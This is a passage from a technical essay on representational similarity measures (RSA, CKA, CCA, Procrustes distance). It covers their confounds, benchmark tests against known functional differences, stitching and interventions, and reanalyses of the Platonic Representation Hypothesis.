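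RSA's defenders can reply that its scores were never meant to identify stimulus features. The distances between activity patterns determine what a later brain area could decode, whichever neurons carry the information. Dujmović and colleagues accept that this is useful and say their results are not an indictment of RSA itself. They dispute the further inference that two systems with similar distances use similar features or mechanisms. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), who include some of RSA's developers, are also cautious on this point, though they are not replying to the criticism. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, they note that researchers can compare activity matrices whether or not the systems represent the conditions in a meaningful way.

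The modulation effect counts against a more ambitious defence, which holds that a representation consists only of its similarities, so systems with matching distances have matching representations by definition. On this view, the same two systems would have the same representations on one set of images and different ones on another.

Both sides recommend comparing activity with explicit model matrices. *Caveats and Nuances of Model-Based and Model-Free Representational Connectivity Analysis* gives the example of two visual areas that look related only because both respond to spatial frequency, the fineness of detail in an image. Comparing each area with a model of the relevant information can avoid this false match. Designed variables provide such models, but they help only if the stimuli separate them from their confounds. In the images of balls, the model matrices for count and brightness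 would be similar.

The modulation effect applies to designed variables too. Suppose a layer's only unit outputs z². Linear CKA between the layer and z is 0.94 if the experimenter samples z evenly between 0 and 1, but 0 if the range is −1 to 1. The experimenter should therefore report each variable's range along with the score.

### When the stimuli make equivalent codes look different

Inputs can also lower a score without any loss of information. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four units that encode an angle. Each unit responds most strongly to one direction, the four directions are 90 degrees apart, and negative outputs are set to zero. Rotating all four directions by the same amount changes the similarity matrix, but a linear readout with adjusted weights can still recover the angle perfectly.

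The four test angles, like the units' preferred directions, are 90 degrees apart. If the preferred directions coincide with the test angles, each test angle activates a different unit, and the dot products between responses to different angles are all 0. If the preferred directions lie halfway between the test angles, the responses to neighbouring angles have a dot product of 0.5.

Linear CKA between these units and the designed variables, the sine and cosine of the angle, is 0.82 in the first arrangement and 1 in the second. The difference comes from using only four angles. With angles sampled evenly around the circle, CKA is about 0.97 however the preferred directions are turned, because turning every angle by the same amount does not change the similarities in Z. The problem remains when comparing two networks, even with dense sampling, because their preferred directions may be turned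 by different amounts.

### Correlated designed variables

One designed variable can confound another. If z₁ and z₂ are correlated, a network that has learned only z₁ will also show similarity to z₂.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, analyse the case where z₁ causes z₂. Let z₂ = a·z₁ + e, where e is noise independent of z₁, and suppose a code contains z₁ and nothing else. Then:

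R²(z₂) = R²(z₁) × a²Var(z₁) / (a²Var(z₁) + Var(e))

The fraction of variance in z₂ that z₁ linearly explains is their squared correlation. It depends only on the simulator, so a high R² for z₂ may be evidence about the simulator rather than the network.

For example, a layer might have a single unit that outputs z₁, one of two standardised variables with a correlation of 0.9. The table compares the layer's scores with those it would get if the experimenter had sampled the variables independently.

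| Score of a layer that contains only z₁ | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² for z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Probe R² for z₂ | 0.81 | 0 |
| Linear CKA with z₂ alone | 0.81 | 0 |
| Linear CKA with both variables | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Sum of canonical correlations with both variables, divided by 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probe R² for the part of z₂ that z₁ does not predict | 0 | 0 |

With correlated variables, the average probe R² is 0.905 and CKA is 0.95, so most readers would wrongly conclude that the network had recovered both variables. CCA avoids this error because it whitens Z, but only if the experimenter divides by the number of designed variables. R² was not misleading when Joshi and colleagues varied the correlation in their tests, because the mixed codes in those tests had lost no information.

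The MCC of a mixed code also rises with the correlation between the variables. If two units output 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, the MCC is 0.89 when the variables are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Yao and colleagues claim that the MCC of a mixed code can reach 1, which is true only in the limit of perfect correlation.

They also trained networks on simulated data with causally linked variables. The code from their best network should have contained only z₁. Its R² was 0.998 for z₁, but also 0.75 for z₂ and 0.80 for z₃. When they deliberately mixed z₂ and z₃ into the code, R² for these variables fell to 0.54 and 0.66. Presumably the added parts partly cancelled the information that the code already carried through z₁.

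T-MEX, proposed as an alternative, tests whether a code is still associated with each variable once all the other variables are known. It counts the results that differ from what the claim of recovery predicts, so 0 is a perfect score. Over 50 simulated data sets, the count averaged 0.12 for the good code and 2 for the deliberately mixed one. Two tests at the 5% level would produce about 0.1 errors by chance, so 0.12 is close to the best possible result. T-MEX records only whether an association is statistically significant, so with enough data a trace of z₂ counts as much as a complete copy.

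### What control of the simulator allows

Neuroscientists often have to work around correlations in their stimuli. *Dorsolateral prefrontal activity supports a cognitive space organization of cognitive control* used different stimulus locations for different people and compared brain activity across 35 participants to separate the type of conflict in a task from the orientation of the stimulus's location.

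In a simulator, the experimenter can often draw each variable independently. A cart and pole left to run will visit correlated positions and velocities, but the experimenter can set the starting state directly and simulate only the few frames the network needs. Some independent combinations will be unfamiliar to a network trained on correlated states. The experimenter should refit the probe on the new examples, because weights fitted to the old ones may have relied on z₁ to predict z₂. A low score after refitting could still mean that the network encodes z₂ only in familiar states.

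Confounds outside the list of designed variables need separate tests, because removing one can create another. For example, the experimenter could shrink the balls as their number rises so that brightness no longer reveals the number, but then ball size would. One solution is to apply the same probe, without refitting, to two test sets, one with total brightness fixed and one with ball size fixed. A probe that relies on either cue fails on the set where that cue is fixed.

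Where the simulator's rules make independent sampling impossible, the experimenter can score each variable after removing the others:

1. Fit a regression that predicts z₂ from all the other designed variables.
2. Subtract the prediction from z₂, which leaves the part that the others do not explain.
3. Fit a probe from the layer to that remainder, and score it on held-out examples.

The remainder gets smaller as the correlation between the variables rises, so small errors in the layer matter more. Suppose a layer contains z₁ exactly and z₂ with an added error of variance 0.05. A probe for z₂ has an R² of at least 0.96 at correlations of both 0.9 and 0.99. R² for the remainder falls from 0.79 to 0.28 between those correlations, although the layer encodes z₂ equally accurately. Sampling the variables independently avoids this loss, so it is better wherever the simulator allows it.

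## Tests of the indices against known functional differences

An index's formula shows which differences it can miss, but not how often those misses matter in trained networks. To find out, researchers collect representations whose functional differences they already know and check whether the index tracks them. A functional difference is a difference in what a probe can decode from a representation, or in how the network behaves. A good index should change when there are functional differences (sensitivity) and stay the same when a change has no functional effect (specificity).

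Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed this approach in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, when CKA and PWCCA gave conflicting results about which layers of different networks were most alike. They tested linear CKA, PWCCA, two plain averages of canonical correlations, and Procrustes distance, an older measure that the papers introducing SVCCA and PWCCA did not mention.

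### Changing the seed and deleting components

Their first two tests used BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers of 768 units. To test specificity, they compared networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. These networks make very similar predictions on ordinary data, so a good index should rate their matching layers as similar.

Averaged over five pairs of networks trained from different seeds, PWCCA distance was greater between the two networks' seventh layers than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. PWCCA was therefore more sensitive to a change of seed than to a large change of depth. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance fell in between, with layers having to be four or five apart before the effect of depth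 exceeded that of the seed.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what remained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probe was right 80% of the time on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the full and reduced layers exceeded the distance between two networks with different seeds.

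| Index | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of components even when only about 23 of the 768 remained, because the largest components dominate its score. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

PWCCA's good result depends on how many canonical correlations Ding and colleagues counted. They included one for every unit of the full layer, so each deleted direction counts as a correlation of 0. Every direction that survives a deletion still has a correlation of 1 with the original layer, so every reduced layer would have scored 1 if Ding and colleagues had averaged over the smaller of the two dimensions, as the usual definition of mean CCA does.

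### Procrustes distance

To compute Procrustes distance, a researcher centres both matrices, divides each by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and rotates one to match the other as closely as possible. If one matrix has fewer columns, columns of zeros make up the difference. The sum of the squared differences that remain is:

squared distance = 2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀZ)

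The sum of singular values lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a similarity score.

Ding and colleagues explain why the Procrustes distance falls between CCA and CKA by considering two representations with the same principal components but different variances along them. CCA treats the two as identical. The squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between the components' standard deviations, after normalisation. CKA multiplies the variances together, which gives the largest components far more weight.

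If a researcher removes directions that hold a share f of a layer's variance, the Procrustes similarity between the original and the edited copy is √(1 − f). Removing a component with 5% of the variance lowers Procrustes similarity to 0.975, while CKA stays above 0.995 if the largest component has half the variance.

The Procrustes similarity between a layer and a single designed variable z is the square root of the share of the layer's variance that z accounts for. For the hard feature in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, it would be about 0.22, which is higher than that feature's CKA but still very low.

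The three invented layers give the same picture, with the designed variables in raw units:

| Layer | Lowest probe R² | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.0035 | 0.07 |
| C | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Procrustes similarity makes both of CKA's mistakes, in a slightly milder form.

### Rank correlations with probe accuracy and behaviour

The two BERT tests relied on intuitions about which differences matter. Ding and colleagues replaced these with a procedure that works for any measurable ability:

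1. Collect representations that differ in some way, such as seed or depth.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

The accuracy is either a probe's or the whole network's on unusual test data. The language networks in the whole-network tests had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The image networks were small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives Spearman rank correlations. The researchers could not compute PWCCA for the image networks because their layers had more dimensions than there were examples.

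| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth, language | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and depth, language | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components, language | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, language | Accuracy on pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
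| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, language | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, language | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed and depth, images | Probe: 100 kinds of object | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and depth, images | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed, images | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

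CKA performed best when depth varied, and PWCCA performed best when components were missing. Procrustes distance was close to the best index in both cases and had the highest average over the language tests, at 0.580 against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. These averages are too close to rank the three with much confidence.

The high correlations in the first three rows are weaker evidence than they appear. Probe accuracy depends strongly on depth, so an index can do well in the first two rows by measuring only how far apart two layers are. Accuracy also falls as more components are deleted, so an index can do well in the third row by, in effect, counting the missing components.

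The test on misleading word overlap is more informative. All 100 networks started from the same pretrained BERT and performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The indices partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary sentences alone. Because the seed affected behaviour, the result also counts against the first intuition, that a good index should be insensitive to the seed.

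Every index failed on the tests of antonyms, numerical reasoning and corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy varied less in these tests, or because differences from pretraining and fine-tuning together are harder to track. For a test of recovery, these failures are a reason not to treat similarity between two networks as evidence that they will behave alike in unfamiliar parts of a simulator.

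### Are a few probes a fair standard?

A critic could object that these tests treat a few abilities as the ground truth. A layer with 768 units supports an enormous number of possible probes. If two layers differ in something that nobody probed, an index that correctly registers the difference gets a lower score.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore expect correlations well below 1. They look for an index that does well across many abilities instead of one that excels at a single test. They also argue against another group's proposal to drop indices and define dissimilarity as the difference in accuracy on a few probes, because an index computed from the whole representation might reveal a difference nobody thought to test for. They found, for example, that networks with similar probe accuracy on ordinary data often differed widely on unusual data.

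The reply justifies using probes to grade an index, but a pass covers only the abilities tested. The antonym and numerical tests show that an index can do well on some tests and then fail another.

The objection is much weaker in a simulator, because the experimenter knows every designed variable and can fit a probe for each to measure directly whether it is present. But an experimenter who has fitted these probes no longer needs an index to estimate the same thing, and where the index and the probes disagree about whether a variable is present, the probes are better evidence.

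### Six tests on graphs, language and images

*ReSi* is a broader benchmark, with six tests, 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven data sets. It covers language models, image classifiers and graph networks, which classify items from their links to other items.

Two of the tests take their ground truth from predictions. The researchers trained ten networks per data set that differed only in their seeds. They then checked whether less similar pairs differed more in accuracy, or in the predictions they made for individual examples. The other four tests take it from how the researchers built the networks:

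- Networks trained on true labels should resemble each other more than they resemble networks trained on random labels, with groups in between for partly random labels.
- Some training data contained an artificial shortcut, a feature that gave away the label. Networks should group by how reliable the shortcut was.
- Networks should group by how heavily the researchers altered their training examples, a technique called augmentation.
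- Within one network, neighbouring layers should be more alike than distant ones.

The table shows one network and data set from each domain, in this order: a GraphSAGE graph network, BERT and a ResNet18 image classifier. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The other rows show how well the index separates the groups, where 1 is perfect. A random index would score roughly the share of pairs in the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five groups of five.

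| Test | CKA | PWCCA | SVCCA | RSA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 | 0.01, −0.08, 0.29 | 0.32, −0.23, 0.06 | 0.28, −0.14, 0.21 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.47, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.63, 0.40, 0.24 |
| Random labels | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.27, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.49, 0.72 |
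| Shortcut | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.36, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.47, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.43, 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.61, 0.40 | 0.72, 0.61, 0.98 | 0.76, 0.52, 0.71 |
| Order of layers | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.64, 0.20 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.55 |

No measure ranked first throughout, either in these examples or across the whole benchmark. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out, and the CCA family did worse than measures based on pairwise similarities or on aligning one representation with another. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, was the best measure for images. It compares each example's nearest neighbours in the two representations.

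The shortcut test comes closest to a test of recovery, because the researchers planted the feature. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance perfectly separated the networks in the graph and image tests, but in BERT, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64. An index that detects reliance on a planted feature in one kind of network may miss it in another.

Small choices in preparing the data also made a large difference. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one that divides each representation by its overall size and one that doesn't. Skipping this division raised the score on random labels in BERT from 0.49 to 0.86, but lowered the correlation on the graph network's predictions from 0.63 to −0.18.

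The benchmark mostly used the last hidden layer, so it gives little evidence of how the measures would rank on earlier layers. The researchers note that they could not fully control what the networks learned. Two networks with the same training and behaviour may still work differently inside, and the benchmark would then count an index as wrong for correctly separating them.

### Identifying a known network

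In a related problem, neuroscientists ask which of several artificial networks best matches a brain. To test the comparison method, a researcher can replace the brain with one of the networks and see whether the method identifies that network. This test is called model recovery, but here "recovery" means identifying the source of the data rather than finding designed variables in a layer.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used six image networks of different designs, including convolutional networks, a transformer and a recurrent network, each in turn as the target. The candidates included a network of the same design as the target, in most cases trained from a different seed. CKA gave that candidate the highest score for every target. Linear regression, scored on held-out images, usually did too, but for several layers in three of the targets it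 gave a different design the highest score. The recurrent network scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections.

CKA could identify the correct network when it was among the candidates, but could not reliably identify the correct family after the researchers removed that network's design. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets and checked whether the target's own family scored higher. For CKA, the two families did not differ significantly in seven layers of a ResNet34 target, seven layers of a transformer target and one layer of a third network. Regression had similar trouble telling the families apart.

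Natural images and pictures of synthetic objects separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise. However, the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000. Since CKA's chance level is higher with fewer examples, sample size may explain part of the difference.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested fitted linear maps, but not CKA or CCA, under more realistic noise. They used 20 image networks and 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. For each network, they fitted a linear transformation of its last layer to predict these judgements, then used the fitted network to generate artificial judgements as variable as real ones. They then compared how well all 20 networks predicted the artificial data, each with a newly fitted transformation.

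The network that generated the data should have ranked first, but with a few thousand judgements it did so less than 20% of the time, against 5% for guessing, and even with 4.2 million it did so less than 80% of the time. Reducing every network to 500 principal components, so that all had the same number of weights to fit, did not help. The errors were also systematic, with one network repeatedly ranking first on data generated by others. Networks were harder to identify when fitting greatly changed the distances between their representations of the pictures, or when their transformed representations had a high effective dimension.

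More flexible transformations predicted human judgements better but made the networks harder to tell apart, which Avitan and Golan describe as a trade-off. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes limiting flexibility to the strictest class of transformations that still maps one animal's responses accurately onto another's. According to the paper, comparisons restricted this way can detect details as fine as the nonlinear function that units apply to their inputs.

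These results limit what a linear probe can show in a simulator, but not its main use, which is to detect whether a variable is present. If probes predict the pole's angle from three networks with an R² of 0.95 each, the angle is present in all three, but the probes do not show which network's representation is most like the experimenter's variables.

Avitan and Golan also point out that Kornblith and colleagues fitted and scored the flexible measures in their layer-matching experiment on the same examples, so the failure of those measures may partly reflect overfitting.

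### The same function with different representations

All of these tests assume that networks with similar functions should have similar representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examined this assumption in a network simple enough to analyse completely. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps:

h = W₁x

y = W₂h

As in any such network, the outgoing weights W₂ can cancel an invertible linear map of the hidden activity h. They can also cancel inputs that are irrelevant to the task, so the hidden layer can carry those inputs too. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible. These solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In one example, the network solved its task perfectly while its hidden activity, plotted as points, outlined an elephant.

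The reverse also holds, because changing only W₂ gives the network a new function and leaves the hidden layer as it was.

RSA reflects function only for some of these solutions. If the network has the smallest possible weights, or the smallest possible combination of hidden activity and output weights, the training data fully determine its matrix of pairwise similarities. Otherwise the matrix depends on which solution the network has. The researchers moved networks at random through the set of perfect solutions and tracked the RSA scores between them. The scores between unconstrained networks changed unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function. The scores between constrained networks stayed fixed, but two networks with the same function and different constraints still scored below 1.

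Would a real network end up with a constrained solution? Good generalisation does not require one, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Noise in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activity, and noise in W₁ is multiplied by W₂, so the most robust solution keeps both small. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error over P training examples is:

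expected error = (sum of squared hidden activity + sum of squared entries of W₂ + constant) / 2P

This solution is a favourable case for CKA. Suppose the network learns to output two independent designed variables, and its inputs determine them linearly. The formulas then imply that the hidden layer's similarity matrix is the square root of the similarity matrix for Z. If the variables had variances of 100 and 1, their variances in the hidden layer would be in a ratio of 10 to 1, and CKA with Z would be 0.996. If the variables were standardised, CKA would be exactly 1.

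The hidden layer of a nonlinear network can also change without changing the network's output. Braun and colleagues showed this in a network with 1,024 hidden units trained to recognise handwritten digits. They could add units with outgoing weights of zero, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or scale up a unit and scale down its outgoing weights. The noise unit in layer B is an example of the first change if the next layer ignores it. The altered networks were, however, less robust to noise in their weights.

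Training from small initial weights seems to favour compact, task-related representations, which may explain why the indices perform as well as they do. Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of training, not a general principle. This also complicates the benchmarks, because a low correlation with behaviour can mean either that an index is poor or that it correctly reflects two different ways of doing the same thing.

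### Stitching

An index is computed only from activations, so it cannot show whether later layers use them. Stitching tests this by feeding one network's activations into another. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) cut two trained image networks at the same layer and joined the first part of one to the last part of the other with a stitching layer, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from the first network's activations to the second's. Nothing else changed, so the accuracy of the joined network shows whether the second network can use the first one's representation.

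The stitching layer, which maps the first network's activations to the second's, was fitted in two ways. Direct matching chooses the map that reproduces the second network's activations with the least squared error. Task-loss matching trains the map so that the joined network gives the same answers as the second network. With task-loss matching, networks that differed only in their random seeds worked well when joined. On a 20-layer ResNet, accuracy was nearly perfect at most cuts, and the worst cut, after the first layer, kept 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching did worse and failed completely at some layers.

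Direct matching weights errors by their size, regardless of direction, but the later layers may depend heavily on a direction with little variance and ignore one with a lot. This may explain the gap between the two methods. Csiszárik and colleagues also found that CKA did not reliably indicate how well a stitched network performed, since stitched networks with high accuracy could have different CKA scores. They cite related research on networks that learn one task after another, in which CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply.

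An experimenter with a simulator could stitch in the designed variables Z by fitting an affine map from Z to a layer's activations, replacing the real activations with the mapped ones, and running the rest of the network. If performance does not drop, Z contains everything the later layers need for the task. Shuffling one variable across examples before applying the map then tests whether the output depends on it. Unlike an index, this test can distinguish two networks that have identical activations in a layer but differ in whether their later layers use z₁. A drop in performance with the unshuffled variables is harder to interpret, because the layer may encode Z in a form that an affine map cannot produce, such as the sine and cosine of a pendulum's angle when Z contains the raw angle.

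Successful stitching is also limited evidence that two networks are similar. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, points out that stitching works in only one direction, so the second network may be able to use the first one's representation even if the first cannot use the second's. The map can also use directions in the first network that have no effect on its behaviour. And the map needs to produce only a few activity patterns that trigger the right answers, rather than the variety that the second network normally shows. Grant cites a 2025 study in which researchers successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

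### Interventions

A more specific test changes one variable inside the network and checks whether the output changes as it should. Grant builds on an existing method of this kind, distributed alignment search. It learns a rotation Q of a layer's activity that gathers everything about one variable into a few coordinates. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, a target and a source, and replaces those coordinates in the target's activity with the source's:

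new h = Q⁻¹((1 − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source)

Here D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere.

In one of Grant's tasks, a network sees a sequence of objects and must then produce the same number of responses. Suppose the target sequence contains five objects and the source contains two. If the chosen coordinates hold the count, the network should produce two responses after the swap, even though its input contained five objects. The score is the fraction of swaps, on examples not used to learn Q, after which the network produces the number of responses that matches the new count.

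Grant's method learns a rotation for each of two networks and swaps the coordinates between them, in both directions, to test whether the networks encode the variable in interchangeable ways. The results could differ from those of RSA. In recurrent networks trained on counting tasks, the method showed that the encoding of number can depend on the task.

Distributed alignment search suits designed variables particularly well, because a simulator can supply the correct answer after any swap. Suppose a network predicts the next position of a cart and pole. The experimenter copies the coordinates for the pole's angle from a moment when the pole leans right into a moment when it leans left. The simulator can start from the second moment with only the angle changed and compute what would happen next. If the network's prediction matches, this shows that the network uses the angle correctly, which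 CKA, CCA and RSA cannot show.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence because the search may have missed the right rotation, or the network may store the angle in a form that no rotation can isolate, such as a nonlinear mixture with the cart's position. The experimenter also has to choose how many coordinates to swap, since swapping too few leaves part of the variable in place and swapping too many also changes other variables.

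## Agreement between networks as indirect evidence

Outside a simulator, nobody can compare a layer with the true variables, so researchers often compare networks with each other instead. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Networks trained separately score as similar.
2. The best explanation is that they found the same variables.
3. Those variables are the ones that generated the data, which in a simulator are the designed variables.

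An experimenter who has the designed variables can fit probes instead of relying on agreement between networks, but a simulator is a good place to test how reliable that agreement is as evidence.

### What the cosine guarantees

Because CKA is the cosine of an angle, its scores have to obey the geometry of angles. If networks P and Q have scores of a and b with the designed variables Z, the angle between P and Q is at most the sum of their angles to Z. This gives:

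CKA(P, Q) ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

A score of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees. Two networks that each score 0.9 with Z are therefore at most 51.7 degrees apart, so their score with each other is at least 0.62, the cosine of that angle.

| CKA of each network with Z | Lowest possible CKA between the networks |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.805 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

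The same bound holds for RSA when it compares tables by cosine or correlation, provided that all the scores come from the same examples.

Two networks can reach the lower limit without losing any information. Suppose Z contains two independent, standardised variables, and each network has one unit for each variable. In P, the unit for z₁ has 1.7 times the standard deviation of the unit for z₂, and in Q the ratio is reversed. Each network's similarity to Z is then 0.9, but their similarity to each other is only 0.62, even though a probe can recover both variables perfectly from either network.

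Networks can match each other without matching Z, so the argument from agreement rests on a false assumption. Suppose the images also vary in background brightness, e, which is independent of the designed variables. Two networks that encode only e score 1 with each other and 0 with Z. Two networks like layer B that share the same dominant e score almost 1 with each other, and both encode both designed variables. If each network instead has large noise that the other does not share, their score falls to about 0.00001, although they still encode both variables. Neither a high nor a low score between networks therefore shows whether they encode the designed variables.

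Agreement between two networks can bound one network's score with the known variables, but only if the other's score has already been measured. If network P scores 0.9 with the known variables Z, and P and network Q score 0.99 with each other, Q's score with Z must lie between 0.83 and 0.95.

The experimenter can also rule out shared nuisances by rendering every state of the simulator twice, with independently chosen backgrounds and lighting, and showing each network a different set of images. The two sets share only the simulator's state. If one network's activations did not depend on that state, the networks could agree only by chance. Agreement above the level obtained with shuffled examples therefore shows that both networks respond to the state. It does not show which variables they encode or how completely, and two untrained networks would probably pass this test.

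### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known convergence claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the underlying idea that images and text are projections of one reality, and that convergence suggests networks approximate its structure. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, though agreement between networks would not by itself show that people use the same concepts.

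Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision networks and the images' captions to language models, then measured how often the two kinds of network represented the same examples as similar. Their main index was mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. This is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours in one representation that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all examples. With k = 10, chance overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher overlap with vision networks.

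*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a reanalysis from February 2026, identifies two reasons why larger networks could score higher without being more alike. Wider layers score higher by chance on indices such as CKA. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the highest score rises even if every match is accidental.

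The reanalysis corrects for both by turning the permutation test into a score. The researchers shuffle the captions relative to the images several hundred times and repeat the search for the best pair of layers after each shuffle. They then report (original score − τ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, or 0 if the original score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1.

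The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability ranking and its similarity to vision networks. The Procrustes distance figures come from a set of 48 pairs.

| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
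| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed much of the upward trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than shuffled data by both CKA and neighbour overlap. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, so the loss of the trend is clearest for debiased CKA. Debiasing already corrects for width, so the trend in debiased CKA before calibration presumably came from the search over layers.

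The result weakens the original claim less than it might seem to. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA, which is why they turned to neighbour overlap. The neighbour-overlap results barely changed after calibration. The reanalysis therefore proposes a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which examples are near each other but not on the distances between them.

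The evidence about distances is weaker because it comes from RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth, which gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. At such a bandwidth, RBF CKA is close to 1 for almost any two layers, so real agreement can raise the score only slightly.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test. It keeps the lists of neighbours fixed and gives each shared neighbour less weight the more its distance differs between the two networks. As the penalty became stricter, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened. But the penalty was very strict even at the middle setting, where a shared neighbour keeps about 37% of its weight if its distances differ by 1%, and less than 1% if they differ by 5%. It would be surprising if an image network and a language model agreed that closely.

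You et al. also dispute that the agreement is only local. They connected the examples with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all, and found that networks increasingly shared these links too. But the tree is less global than this suggests, because it always links each example to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes arranging the criteria from strong to weak and describing what two networks share by the set of criteria they meet, rather than choosing a single criterion.

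### What shared neighbours show about a designed variable

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 examples are the closest 1%, which is not very local. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the original examples as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision network and one language model, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap between networks that used the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew, so the drop is not simply a property of the index. The overlap between images and text also stayed stable when k grew with the collection. They conclude that vision and language networks share coarse categories but arrange the examples within them differently. They also found that the trend with language ability levels off for recent models.

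A rough calculation supports the point about the small collection. Suppose two networks agree only on which of several equal groups an example belongs to, and arrange the examples within each group in unrelated ways. With 1,024 examples, about 14 groups would produce an overlap of 0.135. With 15 million examples, an overlap of 0.008 corresponds to about 12,000 groups of 1,250 examples each. The networks therefore seem to share much more than a dozen broad categories, but they are far from arranging individual examples in the same way.

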